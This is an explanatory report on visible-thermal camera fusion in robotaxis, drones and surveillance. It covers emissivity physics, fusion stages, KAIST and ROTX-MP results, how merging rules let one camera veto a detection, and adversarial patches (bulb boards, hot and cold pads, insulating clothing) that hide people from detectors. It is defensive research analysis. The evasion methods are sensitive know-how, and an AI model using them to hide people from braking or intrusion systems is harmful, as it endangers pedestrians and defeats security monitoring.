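# Security risks of combined visible and infrared camera systems in autonomous driving and surveillance

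## How visible and thermal cameras are combined, and why

A visible-thermal camera system uses software to combine the output of an ordinary colour camera and a thermal camera, which forms its image from heat. Engineers fit these systems to robotaxis, drones and guarded sites because an ordinary camera works poorly in darkness, glare and fog. The software is usually an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each person or vehicle in the image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A braking system or an alarm then acts on the boxes. Security researchers study how someone could make the detector miss a real object or report one that does not exist, and whether adding the thermal camera makes this harder.

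### What each camera measures

A visible (RGB) camera records reflected red, green and blue light, so it needs a source such as the sun, a street lamp or a headlamp. Most of what it records about a pedestrian is the colour and texture of their clothes. A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation (about 8 to 14 micrometres) that objects emit themselves, so it works without a lamp.

*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a thermal camera as having an array of bolometers, tiny elements that convert small differences in received heat into electrical signals, instead of the photodiodes used in a visible camera. Ordinary glass blocks long-wave infrared, so thermal lenses are made of materials such as germanium or zinc selenide.

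How strongly a surface radiates depends on its temperature and its material. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the radiated power per square metre, $j$, as

$$j = \epsilon \, \sigma \, T^4$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature in kelvin, $\sigma$ is a constant of about $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and $\epsilon$ is the emissivity: how strongly the surface radiates compared with an ideal radiator at the same temperature, from 0 to 1.

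*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses emissivities of about 0.90 for industrial ceramic and 0.15 for polished aluminium. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), the ceramic radiates 0.90 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or about 413 watts per square metre, six times as much as the aluminium's 69. Radiation also increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, which is why a warm body stands out against a cool street. Warming the ceramic by only 10 kelvin raises its output by 14%, to about 471 watts per square metre.

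A camera's readings would differ from these figures because the law adds up radiation at all wavelengths, while the camera detects only one band. More importantly, an opaque surface that emits poorly reflects well, so the aluminium also reflects 85% of the heat radiation from its surroundings towards the camera. If the surroundings are also at 300 kelvin, this reflection exactly makes up for the weaker emission, and the contrast with the ceramic disappears. Under a cold, clear sky, the metal looks cold. Huang and colleagues leave reflection out of their model because, they argue, emission dominates in typical driving conditions. That is hard to accept for a surface with an emissivity of 0.15, and the omission is a reason to trust photographed thermal patterns over simulated ones.

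### Near-infrared is something else

The term "infrared camera" covers both near-infrared and thermal cameras, which work differently. Near-infrared is light just beyond red, invisible to people. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses a range of 850 to 950 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the wavelength that a thermal camera records. Objects at everyday temperatures emit practically no near-infrared, so a near-infrared camera collects reflected light through ordinary glass, as a visible camera does. The light often comes from a lamp beside the lens. Many "night vision" security cameras work this way. Ordinary colour-camera sensors can also detect near-infrared, but thermal cameras do not respond to it. A near-infrared lamp can therefore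 disturb the visible camera in a visible-thermal pair without affecting the thermal one.

The difference between near-infrared and thermal imaging also matters for regulation. NHTSA's rule specifies how the dummy car in its braking tests must reflect near-infrared. When the agency asked whether the pedestrian mannequins should also have a heat signature, the thermal-imaging companies Teledyne and Owl AI explained how the 8-to-14-micrometre band separates pedestrians from other objects. The motorists' association AAA supported the idea, especially for night tests. NHTSA answered that it lacked the research to write a test protocol. A mannequin at air temperature is hard for a thermal camera to detect, so a carmaker that adds a thermal camera can expect little improvement in its official test results.

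### Early, mid and late fusion

Fusion means combining the visible and thermal data into one result. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing detectors by the stage at which they combine the data.

In early fusion, the software merges the images pixel by pixel. The simplest version stacks three colour channels and one thermal channel into a four-channel image and feeds it to a single network.

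In mid fusion, each image first passes through its own layers of the network, which turn pixels into features. These are grids of numbers that indicate edges, outlines and, in later layers, parts such as limbs. The network then merges the two sets of features, and its remaining layers turn the merged set into boxes.

In late fusion, the system produces bounding boxes and scores separately for each camera, then uses a rule to merge the two lists. Systems with independent detectors don't merge the results, so a human operator or another program has to decide what to do when only one detector finds a person.

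Mid fusion has performed best in the direct comparisons. *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2016) tested four merging points in the same kind of network and reports that merging halfway missed 36.99% of pedestrians overall, 3.5 points fewer than the other designs. The paper's explanation, which it presents as a guess, is that features from the middle of a network already carry some meaning but still keep fine detail, whereas early fusion mixes in irrelevant low-level detail. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) also found a modest benefit from early fusion and a larger one from mid fusion.

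In late fusion, a common merging rule takes overlapping boxes and keeps the one with the highest score, so a box that only one camera produced survives. That rule did well by day and by night in the 2021 comparison, while averaging the scores did poorly. *Strip-Fusion* (Kanu-Asiegbu, Jotwani and Du, 2026) uses a stricter rule to cut false alarms. It keeps a box only if the visible and thermal branches both report one in nearly the same place, and then averages the two scores. This lowered the overall miss rate from 8.65% to 8.02% in the version of the detector that uses three video frames, but made almost no difference in the single-frame version (7.44% without it, 7.53% with it). An engineer could choose either rule on accuracy alone, but the choice matters a great deal to an attacker.

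All forms of fusion that produce a single result depend on registration, the alignment of the two images so that the same object falls on the same pixels in both. Two cameras mounted side by side have slightly different viewpoints, and the resulting shift between their images is

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

with $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the cameras and $Z$ the distance to the object. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 20 centimetres. An object 50 metres away shifts by 4 pixels and one 10 metres away by 20. If the software corrects for the distant object, the near one is still 16 pixels off, about a third of a pedestrian's width at that range. Early fusion suffers most directly from such an error, because it then pairs the colour of a person with the heat of a wall. Extra hardware and the joint calibration of the sensors are also the main costs of fusion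 that *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) lists (a VRU, or vulnerable road user, is someone on foot or on a bicycle).

### What the second camera gains at night

The standard public benchmark is KAIST, a collection of street scenes recorded from the roof of a car. According to *Illumination-aware Faster R-CNN for Robust Multispectral Pedestrian Detection* (2018), it holds 95,328 pairs of colour and thermal images with 1,182 different pedestrians, and the test set has 1,455 daytime and 797 night-time pairs. KAIST was recorded with a beam splitter, which sends the same view to both cameras and so removes most of the alignment problem before any software runs, but few vehicles on the road have one.

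Researchers score detectors on KAIST by the log-average miss rate. A detector with a low confidence threshold finds more people but also reports more phantoms, so a single miss rate would mean little. The score averages the miss rate at nine settings, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. Lower is better. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues give these figures for pedestrians who are taller than 55 pixels and at most partly hidden:

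| Detector | Missed by day (%) | Missed at night (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visible camera only | 18.95 | 30.81 |
| Thermal camera only | 24.83 | 15.69 |
| Strip-Fusion, single frame | 9.11 | 4.34 |
| MS-DETR, the best rival at night | 7.78 | 3.18 |

The visible camera performs better by day and the thermal camera at night, but the fused detectors beat both at all hours. At night, their miss rate is about a seventh of the visible camera's. It is less certain how much of this improvement comes from fusion and how much from adding a thermal camera. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* reports a thermal-only detector with a night-time miss rate of 7.76%, half the thermal-only figure in the table. Compared with that detector, fusion still lowers the miss rate, but by a few percentage points.

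The good scores also come from tests on fairly easy pedestrians. When Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues counted everyone, however small or hidden, single-frame Strip-Fusion missed 23.89%, compared with 44.90% for the visible camera and 41.67% for the thermal one. It missed 34.41% of unobstructed people under 45 pixels tall. Strip-Fusion is also slow. With three-frame input, it processed 2.7 frames a second, while the KAIST cameras recorded 20.

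The KAIST result was reversed on CVC-14, a second street dataset whose visible and thermal images are poorly aligned. At night, the thermal-only detector missed 62.99% of pedestrians and the visible-only detector missed 34.63%. The scoring probably explains part of this, because it used boxes drawn on the visible images, so a correct thermal box in a shifted position could count as a miss. But a fusion system on a real vehicle has to cope with the same shift. The best fused detector in the comparison missed 7.71% of pedestrians at night.

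### The US rule on braking for pedestrians

Detecting people in the dark matters for safety because 77% of US pedestrian deaths occur in dark conditions, according to NHTSA's 2024 rule. The rule requires new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians and includes tests at no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light on an unlit road under the moon. The daylight tests start at 2,000 lux.

NHTSA ran the night tests on six model year 2023 cars. With high beams, five cars met the requirement for a pedestrian crossing from the right, all six for a standing pedestrian, and four for a pedestrian walking along the road. With low beams, the numbers fell to four, three and one. The low-beam results matter more because most drivers rarely use high beams.

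The rule does not require carmakers to use thermal cameras, because it sets a result and lets them choose the equipment. Suppliers told the agency that infrared sensors would make dark roads safer, but the agency assumed in its cost estimate that about 95% of new vehicles would need only software upgrades and that the rest would add a radar.

That estimate now looks optimistic. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the headline, the extension is only a proposal, open for comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register.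 *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the upper speed for pedestrian braking as 45 miles an hour and quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and found it odd given the government's push to speed up self-driving cars.

### Where the cameras are in use

Self-driving companies have adopted thermal cameras ahead of the regulator. Bhupathiraju and colleagues name Zoox, Nuro and Waymo Via among those that have put the cameras in their vehicles, and DJI and Skydio among the makers of drones that use them to avoid obstacles and navigate in poor visibility.

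A newer example is the R2, a robotaxi that the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi developed with the carmaker GAC Aion. Its 33 sensors include a thermal camera from Raytron, according to Gasgoo's *Didi & Raytron Advance Thermal Imaging for Next-Gen Robotaxis in 2026* (2026). Raytron supplied the text of that article, so its claims need checking. Raytron claims the camera detects people up to 300 metres away. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall spans a third of a degree, or about seven pixels if the sensor's 512 rows cover a vertical view of 25 degrees. A lens with a narrower view would put more pixels on the person but cover less of the scene. On KAIST, whose images have the same resolution, the thermal-only detector missed two thirds of unobstructed people under 45 pixels tall. In the same Gasgoo article, Zhang Bo, chief executive of Didi Autonomous Driving, describes a test in which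 the camera picked out a drunk person lying by a dim road at 100 metres. That is a more believable working range, though the evidence is still an anecdote from Raytron's customer.

The article also claims that detection works regardless of clothing colour or camouflage. This is physically sound for colour but wrong for clothing in general. Kanu-Asiegbu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a heat-insulating jacket hid pedestrians from the thermal camera, and fused detectors struggled to find them even though the visible image showed them clearly.

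Road tunnels are a large market for fixed cameras. According to *Wärmebildtechnik soll Verkehrssysteme sicherer machen*, an article in the German trade magazine VerkehrsRundschau, more than 4,000 tunnels worldwide use Teledyne FLIR's thermal imaging and automatic incident detection. This is the company's figure, and it indicates how widespread thermal cameras are, not how many operators combine them with visible ones or how well they detect anything. Perimeter security cameras have a simpler task, which is to find a person where nobody should be. Much of the earlier attack research that Bhupathiraju and colleagues review concerned such fixed surveillance cameras, with attackers wearing materials that changed their bodies' heat pattern.

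### From the scene to the brake or the alarm

Between the pedestrian and the brake lie several steps, and an attacker can interfere at each of them.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects reflect light and emit heat | Clothing, printed patterns, surface materials, lamps, warm objects |
| Lens | Optics focus the radiation | Stray light or heat that forms a flare or ghost image |
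| Sensor | Photodiodes or bolometers produce a signal | Invisible light that disturbs the visible sensor; electromagnetic interference |
| Internal processing | The camera corrects drift between pixels (calibration) and stretches contrast (equalization) | Heat that skews these corrections |
| Registration | Software aligns the two images | The position of one image relative to the other |
| Fusion and detection | A network or a rule turns two images into one list of boxes | The image data, or an object in the scene designed around the network's weaknesses |
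| Decision | The vehicle brakes, or the site raises an alarm | The boxes, the video stream or the alarm itself, through the network |

The upper rows require little more than a place in the camera's view. The lower rows mostly require access to software or the network, and an attacker with that access may not need optical methods. The camera's own processing falls in between. It runs inside a closed device but responds to the scene, so an attacker can disrupt it with outside heat without touching the camera.

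### Two harms, and how researchers count them

An attack can make the system miss a real person or vehicle, or report an object that is not there. A missed object may lead to a collision or let an intruder pass without an alarm. On a road, a false detection can trigger emergency braking in front of other traffic, a danger on which NHTSA requests comments in its 2026 proposal. At a fence, a false detection sends out a guard unnecessarily, and after enough false alarms the guard may stop responding.

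The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Zhu and colleagues compute it as the share of target pedestrians whom the detector fails to report. A pedestrian counts as reported only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.6 and its box matches the true one with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, meaning that the area the boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. A person detected with a confidence of 0.55 therefore counts as hidden, and a lower confidence threshold might give a lower success rate on the same images.

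Papers that report an attack success rate also need to report the clean miss rate, which is the share of targets the detector misses with no attack present. If a detector misses 10 in 100 people in ordinary clothes and 60 in 100 in patterned ones, the attack success rate is 60%, but the pattern accounts for only 50 percentage points. At long range, even the best fused detectors on KAIST miss a third of pedestrians, so a paper that omits the clean rate can make a weak attack look strong.

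Other researchers report mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision summarizes precision across levels of recall as a score from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean of that score over the object classes. Missed objects and false detections both lower mAP, so a fall in mAP alone does not show which error occurred. Single-image scores also do not translate directly into accidents. A car may miss a pedestrian in one frame and detect him in the next, but if it misses him for three seconds, it may not have time to stop.

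Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the detector's internals and can tune the pattern against them, while a black-box attacker does not know them. Both labels describe only knowledge of the detector. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' black-box attack, for example, still assumes an attacker who has read the camera's data sheet and may have experimented on a similar camera. Transfer is an attack's success against a detector it was not optimized for, which Zhu and colleagues test by designing clothing against one set of detectors and trying it against others. An adaptive attack is redesigned with knowledge of the defence in place, which makes it a harder test of that defence than the original attack.

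### Must an attacker fool both cameras?

Zhu and colleagues write that the security of multimodal detectors has received little attention because people commonly assume these detectors are relatively robust. Huang and colleagues write that attacks on a single camera struggle to get past a fusion system's cross-check. The belief is that an attacker has to fool both cameras to fool the system.

A trick made for a visible camera rarely works on a thermal camera, or vice versa, because visible cameras record reflected light and thermal cameras record emitted heat. Printing a pattern on a shirt changes the colours it reflects but hardly changes the heat it emits, so the pattern is missing from the thermal image. An insulating layer changes the emitted heat but can look like ordinary cloth in the visible image.

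Even when one camera records a person clearly, the combined system may miss them. If a late-fusion rule accepts a detection from either camera, an attacker must defeat both cameras to hide a person but only one to invent an object. Requiring both cameras to agree reverses this, so erasing a person from one image is enough to hide them. No simple rule of this kind protects against both attacks. Early and mid fusion have no explicit rule, and the network instead learns from its training images how much weight to give each camera. It may learn to rely on one camera even when the other has the evidence, a problem known as modality bias. To find out whether the second camera helps, the system must be tested with a person whom one camera records clearly and the other does not.

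## What fused detectors do when the two cameras disagree

In *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested fused detectors on people who appeared clearly in the visible image but not in the thermal image. Nobody was attacking the system. The volunteers' body heat did not reach the thermal camera because they stood behind a window or wore insulating clothes. In one example, a firefighter in protective gear is easy to see in the visible daylight image, but a detector that received both images missed the firefighter.

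### A test set of people without body heat

The test set, ROTX-MP, has 1,000 image pairs. "ROTX" means that a person appears (O) in the visible image (R) but not (X) in the thermal image (T). Of the pairs, 737 show people behind glass, which blocks long-wave infrared, 150 show firefighters, and 113 show volunteers playing criminals in low-emissivity clothing. The clothing scenes also include normally dressed people for comparison.

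Kim and colleagues trained existing fused detectors on public street datasets, then ran them on ROTX-MP without further training. The table gives average precision in percent, so higher is better. FLIR is a street dataset from the camera maker FLIR.

| Detector | Trained on FLIR | Trained on CVC-14 | Trained on KAIST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty-guided detector (the baseline) | 12.23 | 13.36 | 21.69 |
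| Baseline with the causal correction | 57.09 | 34.96 | 70.44 |
| Halfway Fusion, a mid-fusion design from 2016 | 13.21 | 8.80 | 36.95 |
| MBNet | – | – | 18.88 |
| CFT | 5.28 | 8.58 | 3.64 |

The baseline, trained on ordinary street scenes from FLIR, scored 84.67 on that dataset's test images but only 12.23 on ROTX-MP.

Part of the drop has causes other than missing body heat. In *MSCoTDet*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on FLIR's visible images alone, and it scored 76.06 on FLIR and 54.20 on ROTX-MP. This detector never received a thermal image, so its 22-point loss must come from other differences, such as reflections in the glass, unusual clothing and a different camera. The fused baseline lost 72 points, and its ROTX-MP score was less than a quarter of the visible-only detector's. The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is rough, but most of the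 fused detector's drop seems to come from the thermal image.

Some fused detectors did much better. MS-DETR, trained on FLIR, scored 54.77 in the *MSCoTDet* comparison, about the same as the visible camera alone. Trained on CVC-14, it scored only 15.32, against 31.05 for the visible camera alone, so the training images matter a great deal. The comparison needs care because it lists three older detectors as FLIR-trained but gives them exactly the scores that *Causal Mode Multiplexer* reports for training on KAIST.

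### Where the bias comes from

Kim and colleagues found no scenes in the KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR datasets in which something blocks a pedestrian's heat. People generally show up in both images by day and mainly in the thermal image at night. If the KAIST test set is typical, the label "pedestrian" goes with a clearly visible body in the daytime image pairs, which are about two thirds of the total, and with a warm shape in nearly every pair.

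The rule "no heat, no person" hardly ever causes an error on the training pairs, so nothing in training corrects it. Following the rule is worse than ignoring the visible camera, because the network treats a cold patch as evidence that nobody is there. Heat can also cause false detections. Kim, Chung and colleagues show detectors reporting a pedestrian where there was only a fireplug with a similar heat pattern.

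Lopsided data may not be the only cause. *Representation Space Constrained Learning with Modality Decoupling for Multimodal Object Detection* (2025) discusses "fusion degradation", in which a fused detector misses objects that a single-camera detector finds. An earlier study attributed this to joint training, which makes the layers for each camera learn less than they would alone. Ordinary daytime images can show a similar effect. In *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, the visible-only detector missed 14.56% of KAIST pedestrians by day, the mid-fusion network 17.55% and the early-fusion network 26.30%. Newer fused detectors outperform visible-only detectors by day, so better designs can avoid this loss, at least on pedestrians who resemble the training examples.

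An older remedy is to weight the cameras by the available light. *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems* (Zhou, Chen and Cao, 2020) introduced MBNet, a detector with a small extra network that estimates from the visible image whether it is day or night and shifts the weights accordingly. This makes sense for a dark street, but the amount of light doesn't indicate whether a window or a coat is blocking one person's heat. MBNet scored 18.88 on ROTX-MP.

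### Subtracting the thermal shortcut

Kim and colleagues changed how the detector computes its scores and left the training images as they were. They distinguish two routes from the thermal image to the result. The network can combine the thermal image with the visible one and score the combination, or it can go directly from "warm" to "person" or from "cold" to "background". The correction estimates what the direct route contributes and subtracts it.

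To make this possible, the detector has three scoring branches, one each for the fused features, the visible features and the thermal features. For each label, "person" or "background", it computes

$$S = \log\big(\sigma(m)\,\sigma(v)\,\sigma(t)\big)$$

where $m$, $v$ and $t$ are the raw scores from the fused, visible and thermal branches, and $\sigma$ converts each into a number between 0 and 1. The detector then computes a second score from the real thermal features, with neutral stand-ins for the other two inputs. This is the counterfactual part: what would the score be if the thermal image were the only evidence? Subtracting the second score from the first removes the direct thermal route. If the same formula produces both scores, the thermal term cancels exactly, and only the fused and visible branches still count.

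Suppose a detector's fused, visible and thermal branches score a firefighter 0.6, 0.9 and 0.05 as "person", and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.95 as "background". Multiplying the scores gives 0.027 for "person" and 0.038 for "background", so the detector reports no person. Without the thermal scores, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, and it reports a person.

The detector makes this subtraction only when the visible and thermal branches favour different labels, and this condition proved essential. When Kim and colleagues always subtracted the thermal route, the KAIST-trained detector scored 56.45 on ROTX-MP, but its miss rate on KAIST rose from 8.67% to 12.10%. When they trained it normally and subtracted only during testing, the miss rate reached 27.27%. When they subtracted only if the branches disagreed, the detector scored 70.44 on ROTX-MP and had a miss rate of 8.54% on KAIST.

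The correction raised the miss rate from 5.05% to 5.93% on KAIST at night and from 23.87% to 27.81% on CVC-14 by day, but lowered it from 11.08% to 7.71% on CVC-14 at night. A small increase at night is unsurprising because the branches also disagree when a person is too dark for the visible camera. The correction then discards the thermal branch's output even though it is right, so the fused branch has to compensate.

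Adding pictures of people behind glass to the training set would be a more obvious fix, but Kim and colleagues deliberately avoided it because they wanted to know whether a detector could overcome biased data. Their results therefore do not show whether a few thousand extra pictures would work as well as their correction. The researchers also did not test the correction against an attacker, who could create the same disagreement on purpose with clothing or a heat source.

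### When one camera goes blank

A simpler kind of disagreement occurs when one camera fails. *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by reducing one image's contrast to zero, which leaves a uniform rectangle. The table gives miss rates on KAIST for day and night combined. CPFM is an earlier fused detector by members of the same group.

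| Detector | Both images intact (%) | Thermal blank (%) | Visible blank (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CPFM | 6.62 | 46.70 | 17.80 |
| New detector, ordinary training | 13.46 | 70.72 | 28.96 |
| New detector, training with damaged images | 8.63 | 31.35 | 16.63 |

Losing the thermal image did far more harm than losing the visible one. At night, CPFM missed 80.9% of pedestrians without its thermal image. A detector trained on visible images alone missed 27.42% in the probabilistic-ensembling study, so the visible image contained information that CPFM had not learned to use.

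The remedy in the last row uses two copies of the detector. In about three of every ten training pairs, the software weakens the contrast of one image and shifts its brightness. The first copy learns from these damaged pairs while the second processes the undamaged originals, and a penalty pushes the first copy's output towards the second's. The second copy, which is the one put into use, is not trained directly. Its settings move a thousandth of the way towards the first copy's after each training step. With both cameras working, training a single copy on damaged images raised the daytime miss rate from 16.93% to 19.29%, while using two copies lowered it to 10.88%.

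Without thermal data, even the improved detector missed 31.35% of pedestrians, compared with 18.67% for the visible-only detector in the ensembling study. A system that could detect a failed thermal camera would do better to switch to a separate visible-only detector.

Milder damage to one camera's image harms detection much less than losing the image completely. Halving the thermal contrast raised the ordinarily trained detector's miss rate only from 13.46% to 14.31%. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) blurred one camera's image in a system for spotting drones, and none of its four accuracy scores fell by more than about five points. A detector can therefore look robust in a test with slight blur even if it would fail badly under a complete loss. The test protocol in *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) addresses this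 by damaging one image in graded steps while the other stays clean.

The stage at which the two images are fused also makes a large difference. In *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion*, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built early-, mid- and late-fusion versions of the same base detector and blanked one image at a time. M3FD, a second dataset, has 4,200 aligned pairs. The scores are mAP in percent at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5.

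| Dataset | Fusion | Both images intact | Thermal blank | Visible blank |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FLIR | Early | 76.9 | 40.0 | 65.8 |
| FLIR | Mid | 79.2 | 17.8 | 71.1 |
| FLIR | Late | 79.2 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
| M3FD | Early | 85.7 | 59.8 | 37.1 |
| M3FD | Mid | 87.6 | 64.9 | 46.2 |
| M3FD | Late | 88.4 | 87.4 | 84.3 |

Mid fusion, which is usually chosen for its accuracy, lost more than three quarters of its score on FLIR when the thermal image was blank. On M3FD, early and mid fusion depended more on the visible image. A buyer therefore cannot infer from the type of fusion which camera a detector depends on more. Late fusion lost little in most cases, because it runs a separate detector on each image and a blank image produces few boxes.

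Some newer systems try to measure whether a camera is reliable. *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026) scores each thermal image's reliability from its contrast, sharpness, overexposed or underexposed pixels, statistical similarity to the visible image and alignment. The score then controls how strongly the thermal features count. With corrupted thermal images, this method achieved 43.6% mAP, compared with 38.4% for a fixed weight, 29.2% for full weight and 25.0% for ignoring the thermal camera. With undamaged images, mAP was about 70%. Ignoring the damaged camera did worst, probably because the researchers had not trained the visible half of the network on this dataset. The study used only one training run, and the gain over a fixed weight is modest.

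More importantly, the firefighter would hardly affect a score for the whole image, because the thermal image is sharp, well exposed and correctly aligned, and lacks only one person's heat. AUNet, the detector that Bie, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality*, has a similar limit. It determines which of its visible, near-infrared and thermal inputs are available, which helps when a camera is disconnected but not when clothing hides a person's heat from a working camera. Bie and colleagues note that heavy winter clothing dims people's upper bodies in their thermal images, so partial disagreement must be common in cold weather.

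### How a low score becomes a veto

Late fusion copes well with a blank image, but a faint detection can do more damage than none. The ensembling study's own merging rule, ProbEn, shows why. It assumes that, once it is known whether a person is present, neither camera's image helps to predict the other's. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule says to multiply the two cameras' probabilities for each label, divide by how common the label is, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With two equally common labels, and scores $a$ and $b$ for "person", the fused score is

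$$s = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If both detectors give a probability of 0.9 that a person is present, the combined probability is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.99, because the two scores count as independent evidence. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5. If the second gives 0.02, the result is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 0.16, and the system will almost certainly ignore the person despite the first detector's score of 0.9.

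ProbEn treats a missing detection differently from a low score. The algorithm first groups boxes that overlap by more than half, then fuses the best box from each camera. If a group has no thermal box, there is no second score to multiply, so the visible score stays the same. In the study's example, a person with a visible score of 0.85 and no thermal box keeps the 0.85. A missing box has the same effect as a score of 0.5, which is neutral, while a score of 0.02 counts as strong evidence that nobody is there.

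Detectors usually discard boxes below a minimum score, so a slightly lower thermal score can raise the fused score. Suppose the minimum is 0.05 and the visible detector gives a person a score of 0.9. A thermal score of 0.06 lowers the fused score to 0.36, but a thermal box with a score of 0.04 is discarded and the fused score stays at 0.9. Whether a weak thermal signal hides a person can therefore depend on a cut-off that an engineer chose to save computing time.

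The firefighter case also violates the rule's main assumption, that the two images are independent, because protective gear in the visible image is a good reason to expect little heat in the thermal one. Kim, Chung and colleagues use this link by prompting a language model to describe both images and decide whether a person is present. The model can attribute the missing heat to insulating clothing. This raised the ROTX-MP score from 58.95 to 67.33. However, the system relies on OpenAI's online service, which makes it a poor fit for emergency braking.

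The table compares four merging rules when the visible detector gives a score of 0.9. Strip-Fusion uses the last, stricter rule, which averages the scores but requires a box from each camera.

| Thermal detector | Keep the highest | Average | ProbEn | Both must report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
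| No box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Rejected |

### Either camera, or both

The first rule accepts a detection from either camera, while the last requires both cameras to agree. We can compare their error rates with simple arithmetic if we assume that each detector misses 10% of people and reports a person in 5% of empty scenes, and that the two detectors' errors are independent.

| | Either camera suffices | Both must agree |
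|---|---:|---:|
| People missed, no attack | 1% | 19% |
| Phantoms in empty scenes, no attack | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| People missed if one camera cannot detect them | 10% | 100% |
| Phantoms accepted if one camera reports them | 100% | 5% |

The 1% is optimistic because fog or distance can affect both cameras at once. The lower half of the table matters more for security. Under the "either" rule, hiding a person from one camera only reduces the system's performance to that of the other camera.

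The ROTX-MP results support this. The thermal detector scored only 19.33, but a late-fusion system that kept the highest score still reached 58.95, slightly above the visible detector's 54.20. ProbEn scored only 17.20 in the same comparison, but that version combined early-fusion, mid-fusion and thermal detectors, with no visible-only detector to override them. Its reported miss rates are also identical to the thermal-only detector's, which suggests another copying error.

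On ordinary images, the veto is an advantage. ProbEn missed 8.62% of KAIST pedestrians, compared with 10.78% for the keep-the-highest rule. One KAIST scene helps explain the difference. Both detectors mistook statues for pedestrians, and ProbEn lowered the fused score because at least one of them was unsure. The same mechanism can also remove a real person, such as a firefighter, but KAIST contains no firefighters, so its scores don't reflect that risk. An engineer who picks a merging rule by its benchmark score will therefore tend to pick the veto.

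The system can use different rules for different responses. A car could slow down when either camera detects a person, but use emergency braking only when both detect one or the person stays in view over several frames. At a guarded site, the software could show an operator both images whenever the detectors disagree. Both arrangements need separate detections from each camera, which an early- or mid-fusion network does not normally provide.

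## Patches designed to be seen by both cameras

To hide from both cameras, an attacker usually needs an adversarial patch, a pattern that software optimizes until a detector stops reporting the person or vehicle carrying it. A printed picture can be enough to fool a visible camera, but it almost vanishes in a thermal image. MEC-Patch, by Huang and colleagues, includes a table of materials in which ceramics in seven colours, from white to purple, all have an emissivity between 0.84 and 0.86. If a picture made from those ceramics were the same temperature throughout, it would look almost uniformly grey to a thermal camera.

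### Attacks on the thermal camera alone

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021), Zhu, Li and colleagues first optimized every pixel of a thermal patch, as researchers do for visible cameras. The patch worked in simulation, but it consisted of fine grey noise that nobody could reproduce in heat. They therefore switched to a handheld board of small bulbs. Each lit bulb appears in a thermal image as a bright spot that fades towards its edge, so they only had to optimize the spots' positions. This cut the number of adjustable values almost a thousandfold.

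In simulation, the spots lowered the average precision of YOLOv3, a widely used detector that finds all objects in one pass, by 64.12%. A blank patch of the same size lowered it by 29.69%. In the physical test, volunteers walked the same routes with the bulb board, a blank board and no board. Over 1,853 video frames for each condition, the bulbs lowered average precision by 34.48% and the blank board by 14.91%. Covering part of the body with a blank surface therefore lowered average precision more than two fifths as much as the optimized pattern did.

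A board of bulbs is conspicuous to anyone nearby. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced it with warm and cold pads worn on the body. Each pad appears as a plain light or dark block in the thermal image, so the software could vary only the blocks' size, shape and position. Four simulated blocks achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 40.4% against the detector YOLOv5, compared with 17.8% for randomly placed blocks. In 112 real thermal images, the ASR was above 90% at close range but only about 34% at the longest range, where the low-resolution camera distorted the blocks' outlines.

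The pads have the opposite problem to print. Another garment worn on top hid them from view but hardly changed the thermal image, so the visible camera would have recorded an ordinary pedestrian. The pads were also fairly easy to counter. Retraining the detector on simulated examples of the attack raised its average precision under attack from 43.0% to 91.6%. The researchers did not report redesigning the blocks against the retrained detector.

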